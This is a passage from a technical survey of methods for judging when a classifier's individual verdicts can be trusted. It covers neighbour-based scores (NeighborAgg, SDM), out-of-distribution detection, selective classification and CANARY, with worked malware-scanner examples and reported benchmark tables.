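kNN-UE fits four numbers. NeighborAgg, from Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, learns many more, so it can give neighbours of different classes different weights. It works in three steps.

1. For each class $c$, find the $K$ nearest training examples of that class and convert each distance into a similarity, $s_{ck} = e^{-d_{ck}}$. Put all the similarities in one list $h$.
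2. Take the classifier's output probabilities $p$, and pass both lists through a small neural network:

$$t = \text{softmax}\Big(W^{\top}\sigma\big([\,W_h h \;\|\; W_p p\,]\big)\Big).$$

3. Use the entry of $t$ for the class that the classifier predicted as the estimate of reliability.

The double bar joins two lists end to end, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The three matrices are trained on validation data to give the correct label a high probability. If the three nearest malicious files are at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the three nearest harmless ones are at 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, then $h$ is (0.82, 0.74, 0.61, 0.41, 0.33, 0.30). If $t$ is 0.70 for "malicious" but the scanner has cleared the file, the estimated reliability of the scanner's verdict is 0.30. NeighborAgg can therefore indicate that a verdict is probably wrong, which kNN-UE cannot do.

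With ten neighbours per class, ten classes require about 1,300 weights and 1,000 classes would require 13 million, which is a lot to learn from a validation set.

The table gives the AUROC for ranking right verdicts above wrong ones.

| Data and classifier | Confidence | Trust score | ConfidNet | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.908 | 0.991 |
| Letters, neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.799 | 0.950 |
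| Satellite measurements, neural network | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.860 | 0.918 |
| Credit card defaults, logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.688 | 0.676 |
| Credit card defaults, random forest | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.693 |
| MNIST digits, neural network | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.921 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, neural network | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.866 | 0.875 |

NeighborAgg is best or tied for best in six of the seven rows, but on images its lead over the much simpler trust score is within the variation between runs. The image networks also appear to have been weak. Plain confidence did clearly better on both image datasets in the ConfidNet comparison than it did here, which left more room to improve on it.

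The most impressive figure, 0.991 for letters, is probably so high because the network inside NeighborAgg classifies letters better than the logistic regression it is checking. Logistic regression can only draw straight boundaries between classes, which suits letters badly, while the network is itself a classifier that uses neighbours. If this is right, it would be better to use the network as the classifier. Comparing the accuracy of the top label in $t$ with that of the original verdicts on fresh data would test this.

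The comparison with plain confidence is also a little unfair, because NeighborAgg trains on validation labels. Xiong and colleagues address this in an ablation, training one version on the output probabilities alone and another on the similarities alone. The full method beat both on all seven tabular datasets, by 8.83% in the most favourable case they highlight and by 3% in another. So the neighbours add something to a recalibrated confidence on tabular data. The relative importance of the two sources varied. On a census dataset the output probabilities were more useful, and on the satellite data the network relied on confidence for the classes where it gave the neighbours little weight (the correlation between the two sets of weights was −0.90).

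The score can also help find wrong labels among the anchors. Xiong and colleagues flag examples whose label scores below a threshold, chosen so that at most 5% of correctly labelled examples fall below it. They tried this on 1.3 million questions from the website Quora, which human raters had marked as sincere or insincere. Some of the lowest-scoring questions had been wrongly marked insincere, such as one asking how to start a film production company. But from a relabelled sample, only an estimated 3% of all labels were wrong, or about 39,000. The threshold would flag about 63,000 in the full collection, so over a third of the flagged labels would be correct. Flagged examples should therefore be checked by hand rather than deleted automatically.

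### Similarity, distance and magnitude

In kNN-UE, close neighbours can partly make up for poor label agreement because the two terms are added. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, multiplies them instead and also takes into account whether the classifier was right about the neighbours. The method (SDM) replaces the last step of a neural network. A small additional network, the adaptor, compresses the internal representation of a frozen language model into a new embedding and computes new raw scores $z_i$. The verdict is the label with the highest new score, so SDM assesses the adaptor's verdict, not the original model's.

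The first ingredient is *similarity*, $q$, which counts how many training examples in a row, starting from the one nearest the new input, pass a test. An example passes if the adaptor classified it correctly and gave it the same label as the new input. If the scanner flags a file and the nearest eight examples are all malicious and correctly flagged, but the ninth is harmless, then $q = 8$. If the nearest example fails, $q = 0$, even if all the others pass.

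This makes $q$ sensitive to a single example. Suppose that each neighbour passes independently with probability 0.9. The count averages 9, but it is 0 for one input in ten and exceeds 20 for about one in nine. A wrong label on one anchor can reduce the count to 0 for every input that has that anchor as its closest neighbour, which is a problem if the anchor is a hub. The examples also come from the training data, so the adaptor's accuracy on them overstates its accuracy on new inputs. Later steps use held-out calibration data, which corrects the scale for inputs from the same source.

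The second ingredient is *distance*, $d$, a number between 0 and 1. Measure the distance $d_{\text{near}}$ from the new input to the nearest training example. For each class $c$, find the share $F_c(d_{\text{near}})$ of calibration inputs of that class that lie at most this far from their own nearest training example (leaving out those with $q = 0$). Then

$$d = \min_c \big[\,1 - F_c(d_{\text{near}})\,\big].$$

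For instance, if 70% of malicious calibration files and 20% of harmless ones are at least as close to an example as the new file is, the two values are 0.30 and 0.80, so $d = 0.30$. Taking the minimum is the cautious choice, since the correct class of the new input is unknown. But it can make $d$ too low when one class is much more compact than the other. If malicious files come in tight families and harmless ones are varied, an ordinary harmless file may be farther from its nearest example than any malicious calibration file was, which makes $d = 0$.

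*Magnitude* is the raw score itself. The three combine in a modified softmax:

$$\text{SDM}_i = \frac{(2+q)^{\,d\, z_i}}{\sum_j (2+q)^{\,d\, z_j}} .$$

This is the ordinary softmax after multiplying every score by $d \ln(2+q)$. With two classes and a gap of 3 between the raw scores, the ordinary confidence is 0.95, and SDM gives the following:

| Matching neighbours $q$ | Distance value $d$ | SDM output for the verdict |
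|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.996 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Any | 0 | 0.50 |

An input with eight matching neighbours gets only 0.67 if it is unusually far from all of them. The hundredth matching neighbour adds far less than the first because of the logarithm. As in kNN-UE, the output can't fall below 0.5 with two classes, so a verdict that is probably wrong looks the same as one we know nothing about.

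Schmaltz trains the adaptor with the same formula. The first pass uses the ordinary softmax, and after every pass the program recomputes $q$ and $d$ for all the training examples. He repeats the process with different random splits into training and calibration data, and keeps the best result.

### Accepting only some of the verdicts

An SDM output of 0.95 is not yet a calibrated probability, so Schmaltz uses calibration data to define a region in which verdicts count as reliable. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, gives a simplified version of the procedure. It first caps the count of matching neighbours using the output for the verdict:

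$$q' = \min\big(q,\;(2+q)^{\text{SDM}_{\hat y}}\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is the verdict. With $q = 8$ and an output of 0.996, $q'$ stays at 8. With an output of 0.67 it drops to about 4.6.

For a target accuracy of 95%, the search for the region goes as follows:

1. Keep the calibration inputs whose $q'$ is at least some minimum, starting low.
2. For each class, find the threshold that 95% of the remaining inputs of that class reach with their output for the correct label.
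3. If all the thresholds are at least 0.95, stop. Otherwise raise the minimum and repeat.

A new verdict is accepted if its $q'$ reaches the final minimum and its output reaches the threshold for the predicted class. All other verdicts go to a human or a further check.

The reasoning behind this is fairly simple for two classes. Take new malicious files that fall in the region. If they resemble the calibration files, at least 95% of them get an output for "malicious" above its threshold, and the system accepts them with the correct verdict. At most 5% are left to be wrongly accepted, so among accepted malicious files at least 95% of verdicts are right, on average. The thresholds must exceed one half, since otherwise both labels could pass at once. (Choosing the region with the same data that set the thresholds makes the result somewhat optimistic, and Schmaltz calls it approximate.)

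This argument is about files that really are malicious. A person who sees an alarm wants to know how often alarms are right, which also depends on how common malware is. If the system accepts all files and is right on 95% of each class, but only 1% of files are malicious, then only about 16% of its alarms are right. Schmaltz therefore checks accuracy both by true class and by predicted class. However, the method assumes roughly equal classes in training, and his test set of social media posts has equal numbers of positives and negatives. Anyone with rare positives would need calibration data with a realistic mix of classes, and should measure the accuracy of alarms directly.

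The earlier paper uses a more elaborate method that also accounts for the amount of data. It treats the calibration inputs that score no higher than the new input as the effective sample, and lowers the estimate using a band around the calibration curves. The band is as wide as Hoeffding's bound for a sample of that size, with one minus the target accuracy as the failure probability. Hoeffding's bound is a standard result for random samples, but Schmaltz acknowledges that the way of counting comparable inputs is an assumption.

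If no minimum satisfies the third step, the system rejects every input. Schmaltz regards this as a useful sign that the model is too weak or the data too few for the chosen target. Accuracy alone can't establish a system's value, because one that rejects everything accepts no wrong predictions and passes his test trivially. He therefore prefers the system that rejects the fewest inputs among those that reach the target. A very small accepted group also gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the system accepts 100 inputs of one class and is right on 95, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.89 to 0.98.

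Schmaltz used film reviews, about 18,000 for training and calibration and 1,583 for testing, and then applied the same system to 4,750 social media posts. Other tests involved fact-checking and texts with shuffled words. He reports that SDM remained more reliable than existing calibration methods when the inputs changed, while still accepting a useful share of the familiar ones. He works at Reexpress AI, which publishes the software, so it matters whether other groups get the same result with their own data. A useful replication would compare SDM with a recalibrated confidence at the same share of accepted inputs, and test $q$ and $d$ separately.

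### Estimating the accuracy of a whole dataset

ALSA, a method from 2025, also uses the word "anchor", but its anchors are positions it learns in the space of the classifier's outputs, not stored examples with known labels. It estimates the classifier's accuracy on a whole new dataset without labels, rather than on individual inputs. This is useful for deciding whether to deploy a classifier somewhere new or to retrain it.

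A method that succeeds at this may still be unable to judge single verdicts, because errors in its estimates for individual inputs can cancel out. The constant estimate of 0.90 matches the scanner's overall accuracy exactly but is useless for ranking files. Other estimates with the right average can be even worse. If each of the 100 packed programs gets an estimate of 1.00 and every other file gets 0.889, the average is still 0.90, but the scanner now looks most reliable on the packed programs, where it does worst, and the AUROC is 0.27.

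Inputs that get identical outputs also share the same point in output space. If a scanner clears a packed virus and a harmless document with the same confidence, no arrangement of anchors in that space can separate them. This may do little harm over a whole dataset, as long as the mix of such cases stays about the same.

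## Tests with unfamiliar inputs, and the difference from out-of-distribution detection

Most of the tests so far took the anchors and the new inputs from the same source. A classifier in use also receives inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, which has a large literature, is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the reference data. Distance to stored examples is a common score for this. But a method can spot unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still miss more than half of the classifier's errors, so a good OOD score is not necessarily a good guide to whether to believe a verdict.

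### Flagging inputs by their distance to a neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a simple version for neural networks:

1. Run every training example through the network, take the embedding $\phi(x)$ from the layer before the output, and divide it by its length, so that $z = \phi(x)/\|\phi(x)\|$.
2. For a new input, compute $z$ in the same way and find the distance $r_k$ to its $k$-th nearest training example.
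3. Flag the input as unfamiliar if $r_k$ is above a threshold, set so that 95% of familiar inputs fall below it.

The method uses neither the labels of the examples nor the network's verdict.

Step 1 matters because networks tend to give familiar images longer embeddings. Suppose familiar embeddings have length 10 and unfamiliar ones length 3. Two familiar embeddings at an angle of 60° are then 10.0 apart, while an unfamiliar one at 80° from its nearest familiar neighbour is 9.9 away, so it looks slightly closer. Dividing each embedding by its length changes these distances to 1.00 and 1.29, so the unfamiliar one is now farther away, as it should be. On ImageNet, this step cut the share of unfamiliar images that the method accepted by about 61 percentage points.

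The table gives the original results, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. AUROC here is the probability that a method scores a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. *Contrastive* training pulls examples of the same class together in the embedding and pushes other classes away. The energy score summarises all the network's raw outputs in one number.

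| Familiar data and training | Score | Unfamiliar images accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Confidence | 57.7% | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | $k$-th neighbour | 29.2% | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | Mahalanobis distance | 16.5% | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | $k$-th neighbour | 11.1% | 0.979 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | Confidence | 67.0% | 0.820 |
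| ImageNet, ordinary | Energy | 58.4% | 0.862 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | $k$-th neighbour | 54.7% | 0.844 |
| ImageNet, contrastive | Mahalanobis distance | 63.2% | 0.801 |
| ImageNet, contrastive | $k$-th neighbour | 38.5% | 0.909 |

These were strong results in 2022, but they depended a lot on the training and on the unfamiliar images. With ordinary training on ImageNet, the method accepted only 11% of close-up pictures of textures, but 78% of pictures of places. With contrastive training on CIFAR-10, it accepted 39% of the images from CIFAR-100, which are much more similar to the familiar ones than the five standard sets are. The size of the reference set hardly mattered. With a random 1% of the ImageNet examples and $k$ reduced from 1,000 to 10, the share of unfamiliar images accepted rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. (More recent comparisons, from 2026, score the method on a broader task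 and come up below.)

Sun and colleagues also explain what the distance estimates. If $k$ of the $n$ examples lie within $r_k$ of the input, the density of familiar inputs there is roughly

$$\hat p_{\text{in}}(z) = \frac{k}{n\,c\,r_k^{\,m-1}},$$

where $m$ is the length of the embedding and $c$ is a constant. A large distance therefore means a low density. To get from there to the probability that an input is unfamiliar, we must also know where unfamiliar inputs fall. Sun and colleagues assume that they are equally likely everywhere outside the dense regions of familiar data. A threshold on distance is then the same as a threshold on the estimated probability of being familiar. This assumption suits distance very well, since real unfamiliar inputs often bunch together, sometimes right next to familiar ones.

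### Near or far, right or wrong

Whether an input lies near the anchors and whether the verdict on it is right are separate facts, so there are four cases. Here they are for the malware scanner, with invented files:

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the anchors** | The scanner clears a new version of a popular text editor. | The scanner clears a packed virus that looks like hundreds of harmless packed programs. |
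| **Far from the anchors** | The scanner flags a virus written in a programming language that no anchor uses, because it contains the address of a known criminal server. | The scanner flags a harmless update for a hospital scanner, a kind of program that no anchor resembles. |

OOD detection tries to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones (the table's rows), while a reliability estimate tries to separate the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones (the columns). Even a perfect OOD detector would accept the wrong answer about the packed virus, because that input is familiar, and reject the correct alarm about the other virus, because that input is unfamiliar.

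Jaeger and colleagues object that researchers often say they want to detect a classifier's errors, then test their methods only on detecting outliers. They add that outliers are hard to define when the classes stay the same. Suppose a classifier trained to tell apes from bears is shown a kind of ape that was missing from its training data. People can disagree about whether the picture is an outlier, but "ape" is still the right answer, and if the classifier gives it, rejecting it discards a correct prediction.

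### A thousand inputs

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs. It is right on 95% of the 900 familiar ones and 60% of the 100 unfamiliar ones.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar inputs | 855 | 45 |
| 100 unfamiliar inputs | 60 | 40 |
| All inputs | 915 | 85 |

A perfect OOD detector rejects exactly the 100 unfamiliar inputs, including 60 that the classifier got right, and misses 45 of the classifier's 85 errors. The error rate among accepted verdicts falls from 8.5% to 5%. The detector's AUROC is 1.00 for telling familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but only 0.70 for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

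Rejecting the unfamiliar inputs may still be sensible. Suppose a human reviews each rejected input and always finds the right answer. A review is then worthwhile if it costs less than the cost of an error multiplied by the chance of one, which is 40% for unfamiliar inputs and 5% for familiar ones. If we know only which group each input belongs to, the best policy is to reject all the unfamiliar inputs and none of the familiar ones whenever a review costs between 5% and 40% as much as an error.

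Using more information about the familiar inputs improves on this. Suppose 60 of the familiar files are packed and the scanner is right on only half of them. If the embedding captures packing, local accuracy will rank the packed files below the unfamiliar ones. Rejecting the 60 packed files and any 40 of the unfamiliar ones catches about 46 errors instead of 40 for the same number of reviews.

Real OOD detectors are imperfect. With contrastive training on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues' method accepted 38.5% of unfamiliar images. At that rate, a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar inputs would reject 45 of them and about 62 of the unfamiliar ones. If distance is unrelated to correctness within each group, these roughly 107 rejections would include about 27 of the 85 errors and about 80 correct verdicts.

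### Inputs from an unknown class

A classifier can't be right about an input if the correct answer isn't among its labels. For example, when a malware scanner that identifies families is given a file from a new family, every family it could choose is wrong, so its reliability on that file is 0. A scanner that only distinguishes malicious from harmless files doesn't have this problem, because one of its two labels is always correct.

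Suppose all 100 unfamiliar inputs belong to unknown classes:

| | Known classes, 60% right | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 1,000 verdicts | 85 | 145 |
| Errors that a perfect OOD detector catches | 40 | 100 |
| Errors that it misses | 45 | 45 |
| Correct verdicts that it rejects | 60 | 0 |
| AUROC for right against wrong verdicts | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs now discards no correct verdicts. The 45 errors on familiar inputs remain, so out-of-distribution detection still solves only part of the problem.

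Records of past correctness don't help here and can be harmful. No anchor belongs to the new family, so the nearest anchors all come from known families, and the scanner may have been right about all of them. Local accuracy would then be 1.00 even though the true reliability is 0.

Confidence can fail just as badly, as Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) show in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. Suppose an input has a 90% chance of belonging to an unknown class, a 9% chance of being a cat and a 1% chance of being a dog. A classifier that has only learned about cats and dogs divides all the probability between those two, so it outputs "cat" with a confidence of 0.90. For another input, which is certainly from a known class and has a 60% chance of being a cat, it outputs "cat" with a confidence of 0.60. The first answer gets the higher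 confidence even though it has only a 9% chance of being right, compared with 60% for the second.

They also derive the best possible rule for rejecting inputs when any verdict on an unfamiliar input counts as an error. With $c_{\text{in}}$ as the cost of rejecting a familiar input and $c_{\text{out}}$ as the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one, reject $x$ if

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\Big(1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\Big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}} .$$

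The first term grows with the chance of an error on a familiar input. The second grows with how common such an input is among unfamiliar inputs relative to familiar ones. For example, let $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.2$:

| Highest label probability | $P_{\text{out}}/P_{\text{in}}$ | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.055 | Accept |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.150 | Reject as ambiguous |
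| 0.99 | 2 | 0.407 | Reject as unfamiliar |

In effect, the confidence an input needs depends on how familiar it is. The difficulty is that we usually don't know $P_{\text{out}}$. The distance to the $k$-th neighbour estimates only $P_{\text{in}}$, so for $P_{\text{out}}$ Sun and colleagues assume that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly.

### Confidence against distance under many kinds of change

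Jaeger and colleagues ran a joint test in which scores from OOD detection competed with scores meant for predicting errors. They used six image datasets, among them photographs from wildlife cameras and slides of human tissue, and four kinds of change:

- Unseen subgroups of known classes, such as new breeds.
- Image corruptions such as noise and blur, with 15 types at five strengths.
- New classes that resemble the known ones.
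- New classes from a quite different setting, for instance house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and objects.

The comparison methods were plain confidence, several measures of uncertainty (some averaged over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off), ConfidNet, two other scores that need special training, the largest raw output, and Mahalanobis distance. The tests with new classes excluded the classifier's errors on familiar images, so those figures measure only how well a score separates correctly classified images from images of unknown classes.

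The table compares confidence with Mahalanobis distance for a vision transformer, a type of neural network. The figures are areas under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better, but only figures in the same row can be compared, because the area also depends on how many errors the classifier makes.

| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, same source | 14.2 | 21.4 |
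| CIFAR-100, unseen subgroups | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Tissue slides, unseen subgroups | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 plus new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 plus new classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-100 plus house numbers | 456 | 470 |

Confidence did better than distance in all 12 tests without new classes. Distance did better in most of the tests with new classes, but the house numbers were an exception. We would expect this from the thousand inputs, because when the classes stay the same, the classifier gets many of the changed images right, and a distance score rejects those along with the misclassified ones.

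Plain confidence, or its average over the 50 runs, was the best or nearly the best score everywhere except on new classes. The more elaborate scores were erratic. With a convolutional network, ConfidNet halved the area for familiar tissue slides, from 10.1 to 5.0, but more than doubled it for familiar wildlife photographs, from 62 to 143.

Jaeger and colleagues did not include the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. This omission matters because Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud, and it was much worse than the $k$-th neighbour distance at detecting unfamiliar images in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

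### Whether a classifier's features reveal where an input came from

The criticism so far has been that OOD detection tests for the wrong thing. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual methods don't properly test whether an input is OOD either, and that small improvements can't fix them.

Training a network only to tell cars from trucks doesn't reward it for representing what distinguishes a dog from a vehicle. If a dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the network will place it among the trucks and call it a truck with high confidence. Distance in the network's embedding measures whether an input's features are unusual, and uncertainty measures whether the network's prediction is split between the labels it was trained on, so both can be low for an input that comes from a different source.

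Li and colleagues tested both halves of this claim. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the dogs' features lay among those of the cats. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though real OOD methods have no access to the unfamiliar ones. The classifier still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from a set of similar images of new classes. With features from the largest DINOv2 vision model, its AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1.

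Irrelevant features caused further errors. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated ImageNet from a given unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar inputs will appear.

One test of uncertainty used ImageNet photographs that show several objects, such as a desk with a computer and a cup. These photographs are familiar by definition, but networks' predictions for them are uncertain, and using uncertainty to distinguish them from images of new classes gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks' predictions were also as certain for unfamiliar pictures of striped patterns as for familiar images.

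The argument is convincing about the embeddings of narrow classifiers, but two qualifications matter for reliability. Li and colleagues call the error of their linear classifier irreducible for any method based on features, but a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. No flat boundary can separate a cluster of familiar inputs from a ring of unfamiliar ones around it, but the distance to the nearest neighbours can. The distance experiments all used Mahalanobis distance, so we don't yet know how much better neighbours would do on the same features.

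Some of these failures also do no harm to someone deciding whether to trust a verdict. If a photograph shows both a desk and a cup, the classifier may well pick the label that the annotator didn't, so its uncertainty is appropriate. In a test on language, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the inputs from a different collection of sentence pairs, which uses the same three labels. If the model judges those pairs correctly, accepting them is right. The failure on the dogs is harmful, because every verdict on them is wrong and neither distance nor confidence indicates this.

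Li and colleagues also tested common remedies. Training the network to give uncertain predictions on a set of unfamiliar images improved detection on most benchmarks, but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than ten points. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only for inputs similar to the examples in that class. For example, a network trained on keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers correctly sorted bottles and cans into "other", but failed on hamsters and mice. Combining distance with confidence helped on only some datasets.

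Even a perfect model of the density of familiar inputs can be a poor OOD detector. In Li and colleagues' example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred on 2. Scoring inputs by their true density under the first curve gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Using a wrong model, centred very far to the left, raises the AUROC to 0.92 because it ranks inputs by how far right they are. That is the best ranking here because the optimal score is the ratio of the two densities, as in the rejection rule above. Distance to the nearest neighbours is also a density estimate, so it has the same limit.

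### Separate thresholds for familiarity and confidence

If detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors on familiar ones need different scores, a system can use one threshold for each. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) developed measures for such systems in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. These systems accept a verdict only if the input looks familiar enough and the confidence is high enough. The measures count an accepted verdict as correct only if the input is actually familiar and the label is right.

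One of the measures is an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted verdicts that are correct (precision) with the share of familiar inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly (recall):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

When the thousand inputs include some from unknown classes, accepting everything gives a precision of 0.855, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.90. A perfect OOD detector raises the F1 to 0.95. Also rejecting the 45 misclassified inputs from known classes would raise it to 0.97.

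The other measure is an area under the risk-coverage curve. At each level of coverage, the curve uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk. The table shows areas multiplied by 1,000, for test sets that mix familiar images with unfamiliar ones that are either similar to them ("near") or very different ("far"). The distance is Sun and colleagues' distance to the $k$-th neighbour.

| Test images | Confidence alone | Distance alone | Both |
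|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and near images | 202.6 | 220.8 | 197.3 |
| CIFAR-100 and far images | 368.1 | 347.1 | 334.7 |
| ImageNet and near images | 241.4 | 261.2 | 229.3 |
| ImageNet and far images | 98.2 | 102.7 | 79.1 |

The distance alone beat confidence in only one of these four tests. Combining the two reduced the area by 9% and 19% for far images, but by only 3% and 5% for near ones. The F1 scores changed less. On ImageNet with far images, for example, F1 rose from 79.05 to 79.10 out of 100.

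Some of this improvement is automatic. Since the measure picks the best thresholds on the test images themselves, adding a second score can never make the result worse, even if that score is random. Li, Sha and colleagues therefore also ran a test with thresholds chosen in advance. They combined confidence with a different OOD score, ReAct, set the thresholds using near images, and tested on handwritten digits, which are far from the familiar images. The F1 was 24.4 with confidence alone, 24.9 with ReAct alone and 26.0 with both, so combining them still helped slightly. With the best thresholds for the digits, the combination would have reached 31.9. Setting the thresholds without knowing which unfamiliar inputs would arrive therefore lowered the F1 by about 6 points, several times what the second score added.

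Improving the training helped more than improving the score. An improved training recipe, SURE+, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%. For near images, SURE+ with confidence alone reduced the area from 202.4 to 173.5, while adding the neighbour distance to the original network reduced it to 197.3. Adding the neighbour distance to SURE+ reduced the area from 314 to 253 for far images but made no difference for near ones.

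### Silent, confident errors

Many systems accept confident verdicts automatically, so nobody notices when they are wrong. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for information in the embedding that could be used to catch such errors. Their main tests used ImageNet classifiers on corrupted images, drawings and other renditions of the same objects, and natural photographs that earlier researchers had chosen because they were difficult. Every image belongs to a known class, so a correct verdict is always possible.

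The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, averaged over 77 combinations of image type and severity. Each of the three columns shows results for a different classifier.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Distance to $k$-th neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
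| CANARY (confidence plus distance within the class) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The distance that worked so well for spotting unfamiliar images was nearly useless for spotting errors by two of the three classifiers. The trust score, which compares distances to different classes, did far better. The two methods also differ in other ways, so Shin and Kim varied the components one at a time. Measuring distance to examples of the predicted class, instead of to all examples, had the largest effect, changing AUROC by 5.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the type of distance and 2.1 for the way of compressing the embedding.

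Most of that advantage disappeared when they combined the distance with confidence, where it shrank to about 0.2 points. They conclude that an embedding's information about which class an input belongs to is largely the information that the classifier has already turned into its confidence. This fits the trust score's disappointing record on images. To add something new, their method, CANARY, discards that part of the embedding:

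1. Take the training examples that the classifier labelled correctly, find the 512 directions in which their embeddings vary most, and remove those directions. What is left is the *residual*.
2. For a new input, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among the examples of the predicted class.
3. Compute $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance than this, and express confidence as a similar share, $s_m$.
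4. Combine them as $w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$, with the weight $w$ fitted on familiar validation images.

Suppose $w = 0.8$. A verdict with $s_m = 0.60$ and $s_r = 0.02$ is fairly confident, but the image is very unusual for its predicted class, so the verdict scores −1.19. A less confident verdict on a more typical image, with $s_m = 0.35$ and $s_r = 0.50$, scores −0.98 and ranks higher.

AUROC rose only slightly, by 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009 for the three classifiers, and rose most where confidence performed worst to begin with. Two versions of the same network with different final training showed the same pattern, gaining 0.08 and 0.42 points. CANARY's consistency is more notable. In 379 of 385 tests with five classifiers, it ranked verdicts at least as well as confidence did, and in the worst case its AUROC was only 0.0002 lower. The trust score matched or beat confidence in only 17 of the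 385 tests and fell behind by up to 0.13. These figures measure the ranking of all verdicts, so they don't show how many *confident* errors a user would catch for a given number of reviews.

CANARY can't detect an error if the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class, as with the dogs among the cats. Shin and Kim acknowledge this and suggest that catching such errors requires information from outside the method, such as the raw image.

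### Which information to use

A distance score is enough when the main danger is unknown classes that lie far from the anchors and the classifier is accurate on everything nearby. It is also enough when the question really is whether comparable data exist, for instance when deciding what to collect next. In other cases the choice depends on the kind of error:

| Kind of input | Distance score | Neighbours' labels or correctness records |
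|---|---|---|
| Known class, near, in a region where the classifier often fails | No warning | Needed, and useful if they add to confidence |
| Known class, far | Warns, but also rejects correct verdicts | Come from inputs that aren't comparable |
| Unknown class, far | Enough | Can be falsely reassuring |
| Unknown class that the embedding places among known ones | No warning | No warning |
| Known class, but the embedding leaves out what matters | No warning | Only an average over good and bad cases |

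For inputs from known classes that lie far from the anchors, Jaeger and colleagues' results support using plain confidence, which can keep some correct verdicts that a distance score would reject. The cases in the last two rows need a different embedding or a human check, and so does concept change until someone collects new labels.

A small labelled sample can indicate which situation applies. A user can label 500 randomly chosen recent inputs, sort them by distance, and calculate what share of the classifier's errors fall among the furthest tenth. If distance is unrelated to errors, the share will be about 10%. In the first version of the thousand inputs, with a perfect OOD detector, it would be 47%. A classifier with an error rate of 8.5% makes about 43 errors on 500 inputs, which is enough to tell those two figures apart but not to choose between two similar scores.

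## Evidence from real use: chemistry, malware and hostile inputs

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose both the anchors and the new inputs, but in real use they don't choose the new inputs. Chemists move on to new kinds of molecule, malware changes from month to month, and some senders pick files to get past the scanner.

### Applicability domains in chemistry

Drug researchers use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models to predict a molecule's properties from its structure, for example how strongly it binds to a protein. The *applicability domain* of such a model is the range of molecules for which its predictions should be accurate. A defined domain is a core requirement of the OECD's principles for validating QSAR models, according to *ExNCDIA*, which presents a model for predicting whether a drug can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells.

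Many of these models predict a number instead of a class. We can measure the size of the error, or count a prediction as right if it falls within a chosen tolerance of the true value.

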